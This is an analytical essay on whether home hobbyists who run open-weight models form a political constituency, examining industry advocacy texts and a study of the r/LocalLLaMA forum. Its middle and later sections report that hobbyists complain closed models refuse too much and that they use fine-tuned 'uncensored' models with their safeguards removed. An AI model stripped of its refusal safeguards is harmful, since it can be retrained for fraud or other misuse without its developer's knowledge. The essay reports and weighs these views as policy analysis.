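# The home tinkerer in the politics of open-weight AI

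## Open weights, local models and what would make hobbyists a constituency

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download and run. Most people who use AI type into an app, and a company's servers run the model. A much smaller group runs models on its own machines. It includes hobbyists, who run or adapt models at home, mostly unpaid and not for an employer.

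Hobbyists matter to AI policy partly because companies and investors who oppose restrictions on open-weight models sometimes say they speak for the individual with a home computer. Here, "the home tinkerer" means that individual as the advocacy portrays them, and "hobbyists" means the real people, who may or may not resemble the portrayal. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organized an industry letter opposing the limits, as Masnick reported in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). By November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

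### What publishing the weights allows

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a small amount of code for combining them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output becomes useful. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights by their role, which is to set how the model prioritizes different parts of its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights gets the result without paying for the training.

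The same assessment ranks how much of this a developer releases on a seven-step scale. At the first step, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three steps give access through an app, through an API (a channel by which other people's programs send requests), and through an API that also lets customers adjust the model. In all four, the weights stay on machines the company controls. At the fifth step, the developer publishes the weights. The last two steps add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without.

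Hobbyists use a few techniques for much of what they do with weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, on a far smaller set of examples, to change its behavior or fit it to a task such as legal drafting or a minority language. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes up about a quarter of the memory but loses some quality. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, commonly a small one on the outputs of a large one. It requires only the large model's outputs, not its weights. Distillation matters to hobbyists because it can give a small model they can run at home some of the abilities of a model far too big for any home.

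Many people rely on others to repackage models for easier use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, analyzed the site's download history. They found that three accounts specializing in this repackaging drew over 22% of recent downloads.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models, co-developed the framework. Hugging Face can delete a file from its site, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. The safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are also much easier to remove when users have the weights on their own machines. A hobbyist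 who retrains a model to write gory horror fiction uses much the same technique as a criminal who retrains one to help with fraud, and the company that trained the model sees neither of them.

Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a license that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. The Open Source Initiative, the body behind the Open Source Definition, asks for the same four freedoms in AI. To secure them, version 1.0 of its AI definition requires developers to provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require them to publish all the data. Meta's Llama models fall well short of this definition because they come with restrictive license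 conditions and without training code. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that weights alone do not make a model reproducible. This matters less to a hobbyist, who could not afford to retrain the model anyway, than to a scientist, who may need to reproduce it. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) found both purists who held out for a strict definition of open source and pragmatists who were glad to get the weights on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running models at home.

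### Local and hosted inference

Inference means running a trained model on input text to produce output text. Hosted inference runs on a provider's servers, and the user pays by subscription or by the token (a word or part of a word). Local inference runs on hardware the user owns. Hosted inference is the norm, and *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) starts from the observation that frontier models in central data centers handle most queries.

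Running a model locally avoids the per-token price, which *HARISSA* (2026) puts at $50 per million output tokens for a frontier model. No third party sees the user's data, and no provider can change the model overnight. But the user has to buy the machine, and ordinary machines run small models. At the April 2026 prices in *OpenJarvis* (2026), a $999 Mac Mini handles a model of about 9 billion parameters. The *Intelligence per Watt* experiments found small local models competitive with frontier models on many tasks. According to *HARISSA*, the queries they get wrong tend to be complex ones that need specialized knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

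Open weights and local inference are easy to confuse, and much of the political argument depends on the distinction. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model and charge for it, subject to the license, so a release can benefit cloud companies even if hardly any hobbyists run the model at home. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialized hardware while others fit on a personal device, and that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. A law about "open-weight models" would cover both a model that fits on a phone and one that fills a rack of servers.

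### Who counts as a developer

The word "developer" covers at least four groups: hobbyists, startups, academic researchers, and people employed by large firms to work on models and tools. Startups, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calls "Little Tech", often build products on models they did not train. Academic researchers want the weights because some kinds of research, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer, require direct access to them. All four groups may download the same file, and download counts do not distinguish between them.

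SlashData (2025), a market research company, surveyed more than 11,000 developers between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 10.1% were purely hobbyists, while 36.2% were purely professional and 41.2% wrote software both for work and as hobbyists or students. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) estimates that the world has 48.4 million developers, which would put the number of pure hobbyists at a little under five million. That number may be shrinking. ShiftMag's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*, which covers an earlier round of the same estimates, reports that the professional population grew to 36.5 million while the amateur population fell by more than a million in a year.

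The number of people who tinker with AI at home could be higher or lower than five million. Most of the programmers in that count may never have run a model locally, and the count leaves out people who install a chat program and load a model into it but never write code.

Download records from Hugging Face have a related problem. Longpre and colleagues sorted downloads by the type of account that had published the model. The share going to companies' models fell from 69% in the years through 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share going to models from unaffiliated individual users rose from 17% to 39%. Amateurs are probably behind some of that rise, but an unaffiliated account can also belong to a student, a consultant or an engineer at a large firm who prefers to post under a personal name. And downloads are, as the researchers say, at best a proxy for use.

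The groups also overlap in ways that better data would not clear up. Lee and colleagues found that many r/LocalLLaMA members sell custom solutions, fine-tuned models, or installations on a business's own premises. Someone who fine-tunes models for fun and sells one now and then is still a hobbyist. If the sales start to pay the rent, that person has become a very small startup that has to worry about licenses and customers, but may keep using the same forum under the same name.

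### Four tests of a constituency

In this section, a constituency is a group with shared interests that can press them through votes, money, organization or recognized spokespeople. This is looser than the usual meaning, the voters who elect a representative, because hobbyists don't elect one as a group. Whether they form a constituency in the looser sense depends on four tests.

To be a constituency, hobbyists need size, shared interests and organization. A group has to be large enough for a politician to notice, though a small group that cares intensely can outweigh a large one that does not. Shared interests are a harder test than they sound, because they must both unite hobbyists and distinguish them from other AI users. Nearly everyone who uses AI wants it to be cheap and capable, so if that is all hobbyists want, they are simply consumers. A wish to run and alter models without asking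 permission would be more distinctive. To act together, hobbyists also need things like members, money and someone whose job is to attend hearings. A busy forum already has some organization, but its purpose is to get software working, and that organization may not carry over into politics.

The remaining test is whether the group can accept or refuse its spokespeople. It draws on *The Representative Claim*, in which the political theorist Saward (2006) argued that representation is first of all a claim that somebody makes and only sometimes the product of an election. In Saward's terms, an investor (the maker) in the open-weights debate presents itself (the subject) to legislators (the audience) as standing for the home tinkerer (the object), a picture based on actual hobbyists (the referent). The picture is always selective, which is not objectionable in itself, since elected politicians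 also portray their voters selectively.

Saward insists that people can always "read back" a claim made about them, meaning that they can dispute it: "who are you to tell me what I want?" To do so they must first hear it, and a statement to a congressional committee may never reach the people on whose behalf it was written. In that case, their silence does not show that they accept the claim. Saward's later *Making Representations* ties the democratic legitimacy of a claim to its acceptance by the appropriate constituency under certain conditions, which requires much more than the absence of protest. But a commentary from the Political Studies Association notes that people may start to see themselves as a group because somebody claimed to represent them. Advocates who talk about the home tinkerer for long enough could help to create the constituency they describe.

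Hobbyists cannot vote an investor or a chip maker out of office, but such firms might still represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes political scientist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between two ways of keeping a representative in line. Under the sanctions model, a group watches its representative closely and punishes failure. Under the selection model, it finds someone who already has their own reasons to do what the group wants. Firms could serve hobbyists well on the selection model, even though no hobbyist selected them, for as long as those reasons hold. That depends heavily on whether the two sides' interests really coincide.

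### Three senses of "interest"

According to the encyclopedia, some theorists take people's best interests to be the preferences they express, while others apply an objective standard. For hobbyists, it helps to divide the objective standard in two, which gives three senses of "interest": what hobbyists say they want, what they materially gain or lose, and what they have at stake as members of a public that AI misuse can harm.

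A firm can share hobbyists' position on open weights without sharing their interests. A chip maker and a hobbyist may both oppose a ban on open weights but have opposing interests in the price of a graphics card. A company may give away a model to sell something that goes with it. The r/LocalLLaMA members whom Lee and colleagues studied understood this and did not much mind, as long as the arrangement kept benefiting both sides. They have a material interest in the arrangement continuing, while the company's interest is in whatever it is selling. If giving models away stops helping with that, the company may still voice support for open weights after its interests no longer match the hobbyists'.

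The public stake is the most contentious of the three. Members of the forum in that study had little fear of misuse and argued that bad actors will exist whatever models are available. But hobbyists rely on banks and hospitals like everyone else, and attacks on these services would affect them too. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Attackers can use these models, but defenders can also run them on their own systems. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest models would come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power. That requirement also excludes hobbyists, so the largest releases may bring them little direct benefit while exposing them to the same risk as the rest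 of the public.

An outsider who tells hobbyists that their real interest lies in safety is also claiming to represent them, and hobbyists are as free to reject that claim as they are to reject an investor's.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Advocacy texts show how firms and investors portray the home tinkerer and what they ask for in the tinkerer's name, but not whether anyone at home agrees. Research on online communities is the best source for that, though it covers only people who post. Code records show who builds the tools for running models locally, such as llama.cpp, which began as one programmer's project, and sometimes who employs them. Lobbying and membership records are evidence of organization because they show who pays, who joins and who gets a meeting, but they miss informal influence. Memory and model size determine what a home computer can run, and therefore much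 of the material interest in a given release, whatever anyone says about it. The thresholds and exemptions in disputed rules show whether a hobbyist would have had any legal duty. The firms' own conduct is perhaps the hardest evidence to misrepresent, since it shows whether a company kept releasing weights after doing so was no longer profitable.

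## What advocates' texts say about the home tinkerer

Firms and investors do sometimes speak for the person at a home computer, but the best-known texts defending open-weight models usually present the beneficiary as a startup, or as an established business that does not want to depend on one supplier. Some of these texts mention hobbyists in passing. The most prominent, the industry letter of July 2026, does not mention them at all.

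### Little Tech as a representative claim

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), a political manifesto from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), sets startups against "Big Tech incumbents". The firm promises to fight for startups with all its resources, to support politicians who side with them and to oppose those who don't.

Saward's scheme, which separates the portrayal of a group from the group itself, fits this manifesto well. The makers of the claim are the firm's two founders, and the subject they present as a champion is the firm. Their audience is mainly politicians. The object, or portrayal, is the startup as "a plucky group of outcasts and misfits" whose path to greatness "starts in a garage". The referent is the actual startups, some of which look nothing like that. A month later, a16z (2024) told a California state senator that many AI startups, including several it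 had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train their models.

Saward argues that people must build a claim from "ready mades", meaning ideas their audience already recognizes, and the startup founder's garage is one of these. It resembles a hobbyist's spare room, which may be why people confuse founders with hobbyists. But founders who start in a garage hope to grow their companies beyond it. Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators block big companies from acquiring startups, that agencies press banks to cut off founders, and that a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains would kill the venture capital industry. Someone who fine-tunes models for fun has little reason to care about these complaints.

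In Saward's account, anyone who claims to represent a group both describes the group and asserts that they are fit to speak for it. a16z has some basis for claiming to be fit to speak for startups, because it owns parts of them and gains when they do. It has no such tie to hobbyists, and the firm's founders do not claim one in this manifesto.

Other advocates use "Little Tech" more loosely. In *AIN Praises White House Leadership on AI*, the American Innovators Network describes its Little Tech companies as "startups, open-source developers, and early-stage innovators". An open-source developer can be an unpaid person at home, so this description can include a hobbyist, though only as a kind of company.

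### Hobbyists in asides

State senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. California's governor vetoed it in 2024 after a long campaign, in which most of the warnings concerned startups. In its letter to Wiener, a16z argued that the law would apply to "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way". If so, it would have covered hobbyists, but the letter's next sentence is about startups. In another campaign piece, a16z predicted that "smaller companies, open source researchers, and academics" would be left out, and didn't mention hobbyists. A coalition letter on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) also omitted hobbyists when it listed large tech companies, startups, the wider business community, academia and civil society as supporters of open-source AI.

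A letter organized by the startup incubator Y Combinator came closer to describing a threat to a person, warning that developers might "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their programs. *Lies and deception*, a post on Garrison Lovely's Substack, quotes this warning and calls it flatly untrue. Because only a person can go to jail, readers may picture a programmer, perhaps one working alone. More than 140 tech companies signed the letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

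A later appeal to the governor, *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, collected individual signatures through a web form. It lists 228, at least four of them duplicates. Most of the signers were founders, executives, engineers or academics. Seven worked for one AI company, Black Forest Labs, and three for a16z or its crypto arm. But the list also includes two retirees, an independent researcher, an unaffiliated software engineer and the president of a French Linux users' club. In this campaign's texts, these last five come closest to being hobbyists who speak for themselves.

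One comment under that letter makes a better argument for hobbyists than the letter does. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, wrote that the open-source community was "reliant on pre trained LLMs put out by big orgs" and that the bill would make releasing them too risky. By his reasoning, a law could harm hobbyists without placing any duty on them if it led large companies to stop publishing weights. The argument depends on which models the companies would withhold and whether hobbyists could have run them, not on any portrayal of lone programmers in court.

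Two of the firm's other texts mention hobbyists. In one, a 2024 op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, two a16z authors wrote that onerous regulation makes compliance harder for startups and for the "researchers, academics and hobbyists who make up open-source efforts". This is a fair description of who contributes to open-source projects. But the op-ed no longer mentions hobbyists by the end, where the authors ask the government to "give little tech a seat at the table".

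*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) gives hobbyists more space than any of the firm's earlier texts. It names them twice, both times in a short history of open-source software. It also tells the story of Home Assistant, which began as a small script that the coder Paulus Schoutsen wrote to automate some light bulbs. Other people improved it, millions installed it, and a nonprofit now manages it. On AI, the paper quotes Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo, who describe language models as "a playground for anyone with curiosity, coding skills, and a good laptop", and the person they describe is almost exactly the home tinkerer.

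The advocates' policy proposals in this text are mostly for people other than the hobbyist, who appears partly for rhetorical effect. They want public computing power for researchers and startups, government purchases of open-source tools, and funding for research. Some of the protections they ask for would still help hobbyists incidentally. For example, they argue that open-source developers should not be liable when somebody else misuses their work, which would cover a person who posts a modified model from home as well as a company.

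In a July 2026 blog post quoted by WIRED, the investor Bill Gurley, long a partner at Benchmark Capital, wrote that "every AI startup, every solo developer, every two-person team building a product" needs good models at affordable prices. The solo developer, listed between two kinds of business, seems to be a very small business too. Gurley's concern is the cost of building on AI, which cheap hosted inference would address without anybody running a model at home.

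In a July 2024 letter supporting open-source AI, Mark Zuckerberg wrote about developers in general and argued that openness was good for them, for Meta and for the world. A year later, he cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for more caution, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*.

### The letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and other organizations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24, and Nvidia and Microsoft host it on their websites. Masnick credited Nvidia with leading the effort, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft shepherded the letter. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had shared it in his first post on X.

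The signatories say open weights benefit startups, established businesses, universities and public institutions, which can build on advanced models without training their own. They expect AI to spread into "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses". Much of their case concerns customers who fear depending on one supplier. They argue that open weights let an organization control its own data, adapt a model to its needs and deploy it wherever its business requires. The letter uses the word "organization", singular or plural, five times and never uses "hobbyist", "individual" or "home".

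Advocates' texts mention individuals only in general terms. They describe open-weight models as those that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". They say that a "broad community of researchers and developers" can find flaws in these models, and that safety may depend on "giving more people the ability to test and strengthen" them. "Anyone" includes a hobbyist, who may well be part of that community too, and "infrastructure" includes a home computer, although few people would call it that.

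The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation. The last two positions could help hobbyists, since restrictions might remove models they use and distillation can produce models small enough for home machines. But the signatories defend both on grounds of competition and national leadership.

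The list of signatories grew quickly. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported, although both sell mostly closed models. Willison counted 235 signatories by August 2. The copy hosted by Microsoft listed more than 270 companies and organizations by August 3, and no individuals.

Some of the later signatories are much closer to hobbyists than Palantir or Dell is. Ollama and LM Studio make programs for running models on personal computers. AI Tinkerers, which runs meetups for people who build with AI, and GPU MODE, an online community for people who program graphics chips, also signed. Their support is some evidence that people close to hobbyists agreed with the letter, but it does not show that their users or members did, since an organization's leaders can sign without consulting them.

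The letter therefore counts against the premise, at least in its strong form. When open weights most needed defenders in Washington, the industry made its case without appealing to the home tinkerer. Because the signatories made no claim about hobbyists, hobbyists have no claim to "read back" in Saward's sense. A weaker premise still holds, which is that some advocates cite hobbyists as supporting evidence that openness is good for ordinary people, usually in longer texts with room for history and anecdote.

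### Texts with an individual at the center

The clearest exception is *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an article by the human rights advocate Alex Gladstein in the Journal of Democracy, dated November 2026. Gladstein asks the reader to imagine a dissident alone at her laptop, planning the next day's protest. If she types her plans into a hosted model, the company can read them and the authorities may be able to get them. With an open-weight model on her own machine, she can plan in private. Gladstein adds that closed models usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which shuts out billions of people.

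The dissident needs local inference because she cannot accept any provider that keeps records a government could demand. A startup, by contrast, can often switch to another hosted model if one becomes expensive. Gladstein has direct experience from two years of training activists in AI with the Human Rights Foundation.

But unlike a hobbyist, she has no interest in modifying models for its own sake and would happily use a hosted service if it were safe. Hobbyists want privacy too, though they usually have far less at stake. Gladstein also concedes that local AI is "still in the early stages" and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need. The scene at the laptop therefore partly reflects a hope about what the technology will soon allow.

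"Right to compute" laws can protect more than the home user. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources, which include data centers as well as a graphics card in a bedroom.

Eight of the texts compare as follows.

| Text | Date | Main beneficiaries | How individuals appear | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed in The Wall Street Journal | 2024 | Startups | Hobbyists, in one aside | Two a16z authors |
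| Manifesto by Andreessen and Horowitz | July 2024 | Tech startups | "Regular people" who gain from growth | The firm's founders |
| Letter from a16z to Wiener | August 2024 | Startups, small businesses, open-source projects | "Anyone" who modifies a covered model | The firm |
| *Open Letter* for a veto of SB 1047 | 2024 | Open-source development, small businesses | A few signers without an employer | 228 listed names |
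| Policy paper by Ramaswamy and Perault | April 2026 | Startups, researchers | Hobbyists, twice; "anyone" with a good laptop | Two a16z authors |
| Gurley's post, quoted in WIRED | July 2026 | Startups, academic researchers | The "solo developer" | Gurley |
| *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | July 2026 | Startups, businesses, universities, public institutions | "Anyone"; unspecified developers | 25 organizations, later more than 270 |
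| Gladstein's essay in the Journal of Democracy | November 2026 | Activists, journalists | A dissident at her laptop, at the center | Gladstein |

The eight texts in the table cannot show how often advocates invoke the home tinkerer, because some were chosen for their prominence and others because they feature a lone individual. Any percentage drawn from them would be meaningless. According to the Political Studies Association commentary, few systematic analyses of representative claims exist on any subject. A real count would need a complete set of documents, such as every comment the US government received when it studied open weights under President Biden, and a record of which groups each one names.

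### The lone downloader as a threat

People who worry about open weights have their own version of the person at home. WIRED summarizes repeated warnings from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that anyone can download these models and tune them to malicious ends. The July letter also uses the word "anyone", but for people with a different purpose. Ramaswamy and Perault recall that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton compared open-sourcing big models to being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain that sold electronic parts to hobbyists.

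The "bad actor" on the other side of the argument is as vaguely defined as the home tinkerer. The Wall Street Journal op-ed quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warning of "bad actors" who might repurpose an open model. The term covers both a lone fraudster and a foreign intelligence service. In Anthropic's response to the July letter, as Willison summarizes it, Amodei warned about authoritarian governments, cyberattacks and biological attacks. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

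Both figures reflect a disagreement about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The letter's signatories grant that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei, quoted in a July 28 column in Fortune (2026), thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would favor attackers. Innocent hobbyists and malicious downloaders can both download the same file, so describing one of either cannot settle the question. The answer depends on how many there are of each, what they can do with a given model and how much damage one of them can cause.

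If Tse and colleagues are right that serious misuse of the largest models takes substantial computing power, then the lone misuser is a poor guide to the danger of releasing those models, just as the home tinkerer is a poor guide to the benefits. Both the misuser and the tinkerer are more realistic with small models, but those models are also less capable. When advocates on either side say "anyone," they can easily shift between talking about large models and small ones.

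### Self-interest and the missing lobbyists

In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024), who studies digital politics at George Washington University, calls the manifesto a venture capitalist's wish list. Karpf argues that a16z's politics follow from its investments in crypto companies and AI startups, which lead it to want crypto to regulate itself and the government to leave AI alone. Karpf adds that the firm opposes Big Tech only when Big Tech competes with its startups, and is glad to sell those startups to the same companies. The manifesto supports that last point, since it lists blocked acquisitions among its grievances.

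Andreessen and Horowitz say that startups "do not show up in Washington D.C." the way big companies do. The letter to Wiener says that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while startups must pay for outside counsel. The Wall Street Journal op-ed notes that none of the 22 members of a new federal AI safety board represented startups.

This explains why somebody should lobby for startups, but it does not refute Karpf. A venture firm may speak up for startups because it profits from them, and startups may still benefit as long as their interests match the firm's.

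The argument that startups lack lobbyists applies even more strongly to hobbyists, who have no legal department and often no budget. But a16z has a financial motive to speak for startups because it invests in them, and it has no such stake in hobbyists. Hobbyists benefit when they happen to want the same thing as startups, such as fewer restrictions on releasing weights.

By 2026 the contrast between little and big companies had also become harder to maintain. The 2024 op-ed presented Microsoft's old attacks on Linux as a warning about large firms that use security to suppress competition, and listed the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those calling for controls. Two years later Microsoft and a16z were among the first 25 signatories of the July letter, and Google and OpenAI joined within days. Artzi (2026) complained that week, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*,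 that self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the discussion of open models.

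## What studies of online communities show about hobbyists

The most thorough source on hobbyists' own views is the study of r/LocalLLaMA that Lee and colleagues presented in June 2026. Most of the forum opinion they describe agreed with the firms on open weights and regulation. Members had their own reasons for this, and few illusions about why companies were giving models away.

### How the researchers chose what to read

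The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments by 61,408 commenters. The posts and comments date from March 2023, soon after Meta's first Llama model made local inference popular, to the end of January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

That was too much to read, so the researchers used topic modeling, in which software groups posts with similar wording and meaning. This produced 56 topics, and they kept the 23 that were relevant to their questions. They looked at the most-commented posts in each and dropped those that were only about closed models, operating-system trouble or particular consumer hardware. One researcher then read the threads, attached a label, or code, to each relevant comment, and discussed the labels with the rest of the team in regular meetings.

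The paper describes its sample as 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another, while the topic-by-topic counts in an appendix add up to 132 posts. Perhaps only 2,270 comments were coded, but that would not explain the different numbers of posts. The discrepancy has little effect on the findings, which mostly describe what members argued, but it makes the counts hard to turn into percentages.

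Two of the sampling choices matter more. Picking the most-commented threads favors subjects that people argue about. Dropping the threads on particular hardware removes much of the talk about graphics cards, whose price is where the interests of hobbyists and chip makers most clearly conflict.

The table shows how often some of the codes came up.

| Subject | Times coded | Example |
|---|---|---|
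| Building tools | 219 | A program that sorts a member's news feed before breakfast |
| Openness as a business strategy | 94 | Meta saves money because outsiders improve its software |
| Sensitive data | 89 | Running a model locally is easier than US medical-privacy paperwork |
| Regulation | 85 | "AI safety" rules are a cover for censorship and surveillance |
| Convenience against openness | 61 | Installing a local model is a "usability nightmare" |
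| Strict use of the term "open source" | 58 | A model nobody can replicate is not open source |
| Experiment and learning | 46 | A developer tinkers now to have an advantage later |
| Objections to censored models | 26 | Blocking sexual content makes a model worse |
| Reliability | 24 | Updates to ChatGPT kept breaking a member's prompts |
| Risk seen as high | 14 | AI companions isolate people and harvest their data |
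| Risk seen as low | 14 | Scammers existed before language models |
| Distrust of profit-seeking companies | 7 | Companies bend the meaning of "good" to suit their profits |

### What members wanted and what put them off

Members wanted control over the model they used. Unannounced updates to a hosted service broke one member's workflows, and another got wildly different answers when giving the same service the same prompt. Members also wanted control over who saw their data. One who used language models in therapy had to keep patients' words on a local machine. Another did not want to send code and documents to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". The industry letter of July 2026 defended open weights as a support for American leadership, an argument that would not have appealed to that member.

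Members who calculated the cost of running models at home reached opposite conclusions. One found that processing eight billion tokens took $20 of electricity, against $400 through the cheapest API. Another found that a new Apple laptop would have to run constantly at full capacity for six years to pay for itself, compared with using an OpenAI model. The first calculation leaves out the price of the machine, which accounts for most of the second. Local inference is therefore cheap for someone who already has a good graphics card, perhaps for games, and a lot of text to process. Owners of such machines valued being able to experiment without worrying about usage charges.

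Members also wanted models that refuse fewer requests. They called the safety filters of closed models paternalistic, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used "uncensored" versions for horror stories and erotic role-play, and some defended the role-play as a safer alternative to pornography. These members saw the removal of safeguards as a benefit of open weights, while the research literature treats it as a danger.

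The main deterrents were difficult setup and weaker models. Members complained of scattered code and long installation instructions, and most thought closed models were better all-rounders. Speakers of smaller languages were worse off. One said only about one open-weight model was good at Finnish, and that it had over 300 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer.

Many members dealt with these drawbacks by using both kinds of model. One used a local model for sensitive material and ChatGPT for quick answers to unimportant questions. A hobbyist can therefore also be a paying customer of closed-model companies and care about their prices and quality.

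### Purists and pragmatists

Purists and pragmatists disagreed about what deserves to be called open, and the purists also disagreed among themselves. One camp of purists demanded the training data and code as well as the weights, so that other people could rebuild the model. The other drew on ordinary software licenses, which never required a program's icons or other assets to be open as long as users could substitute their own. On this view, weights are an asset that users supply themselves, so open code for running the model is enough. The second camp would therefore call a model with open running code and secret training data open, while the first would not.

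Pragmatists cared about what they could do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" because hardly anyone could afford to retrain it. They tolerated Meta's license because its commercial limits are far above anything an individual is likely to earn. Some were impatient with the purists and asked them to be more grateful for what they had received for free.

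The researchers stress the pragmatic view, and their abstract presents it as the forum's position. Their counts don't clearly support this. They coded 58 comments for strictness about the term and 32 for pragmatism, although a comment about terminology doesn't necessarily come from a purist.

Pragmatists are the easier allies for the firms. The July letter was a request that the government not restrict open weights, and nothing in it would oblige any company to publish its training data. That gives pragmatists nearly everything they want, but purists of the first camp would still be left with a model that isn't open source.

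### Regulation, misuse and corporate motives

Members made much the same arguments about regulation as the firms did. They objected to SB 1047's "kill switch", a requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down, because nobody can shut down copies that strangers have already downloaded. Critics on the forum saw safety as a pretext for regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Some thought that companies published weights partly to pre-empt regulation, since enforcement becomes pointless once the weights have been widely downloaded.

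They also warned that restrictions could backfire. If Hugging Face and GitHub could no longer carry a model, people would get it from anonymous file-sharing networks, where a download might contain malware. The sample includes threads about malicious model files, which were a practical concern for members.

Lee and colleagues report low fear of misuse, yet they coded risk as high exactly as often as they coded it as low. The comments may be about different dangers. The high-risk comment they quote attacks companies that sell AI companions to lonely people, and someone who worries a great deal about how companies treat customers can still worry very little about what strangers do with downloaded weights. But that comment is one of fourteen, and the paper does not quote the others.

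The members' argument that bad actors will always exist is also weaker than they seem to have thought. It is an answer to the claim that open models turn people into criminals, but not to the more serious claim that a capable model lets existing criminals do more damage. The comments also concern the models of 2023 and 2024, which were much less capable than the open-weight models of 2026, so they cannot show how worried the same people would be now.

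Members understood corporate motives well. They recognized the strategy of giving away a model to sell something else, which economists call commoditizing the complement. They also pointed out that Meta profited when outsiders built tools around Llama that Meta would otherwise have had to pay for. Most did not hold this against the company, as long as both sides benefited.

They also knew how much they depended on it. One forum member wrote that making a good AI model was "no longer something that can be done in a garage", which is where the a16z manifesto puts the start of greatness. Members pooled resources for smaller projects. When the creator of a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM could not afford to train bigger versions, others donated computing power and trained them at up to 30 billion parameters. But these projects started from a model that a large company had paid to train.

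### Agreement on terms

In the study, hobbyists and firms held similar positions on fine-tuning, safety rules and the release of weights, judging by what hobbyists said they wanted (the first of the three senses of "interest"). The firms had not obviously fooled anyone either, since members discussed the business strategy openly and accepted it. These findings count against the simple critique that firms want profit, hobbyists want freedom, and the firms are using hobbyists as cover.

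The source of this agreement is less clear. The study period includes the whole fight over SB 1047, when investors and startups were publishing the same arguments about regulatory capture and open source. Members may have reached these views on their own, picked them up from the campaign, or both.

Hobbyists can also agree with a firm without accepting it as their spokesperson. A hobbyist could oppose SB 1047, for example, and still find a16z's help embarrassing. The researchers analyzed existing conversations and never asked members whether a venture capital firm or a chip maker should speak for them.

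The members' own condition for their support, that both sides keep benefiting, better explains where interests might diverge, because it makes that support depend on continued releases. The data end six months before Zuckerberg called for more caution about open releases, so they cannot show how the forum reacted. Verum Research's *What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (2026) reports that Meta was quickly losing goodwill on r/LocalLLaMA in May 2026. The analysis is anonymous and its sample is tiny, so it is weak evidence, but the finding is what one would expect if members had approved of the models and never of the company.

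### Individual voices in 2026

Bloggers and newsletter writers give a more recent but haphazard picture, and the motives they describe are familiar. In *No GPU, No Problem*, written for the hobbyist site Hackaday, August (2026) listed privacy and "just wanting to futz about with the technology" among the reasons for running models locally.

A newer motive is the fear that a government will take a model away. In *Trying out open weights LLM-s on hardware that I can actually afford*, the blogger techtipsy had known about local models for more than a year but only tried them seriously after an e-mail from "a government across the ocean" led to the shutdown of a powerful model. Forum members in the earlier study had complained about providers that changed a model overnight. A model on a home computer is protected against both shutdowns and changes by the provider.

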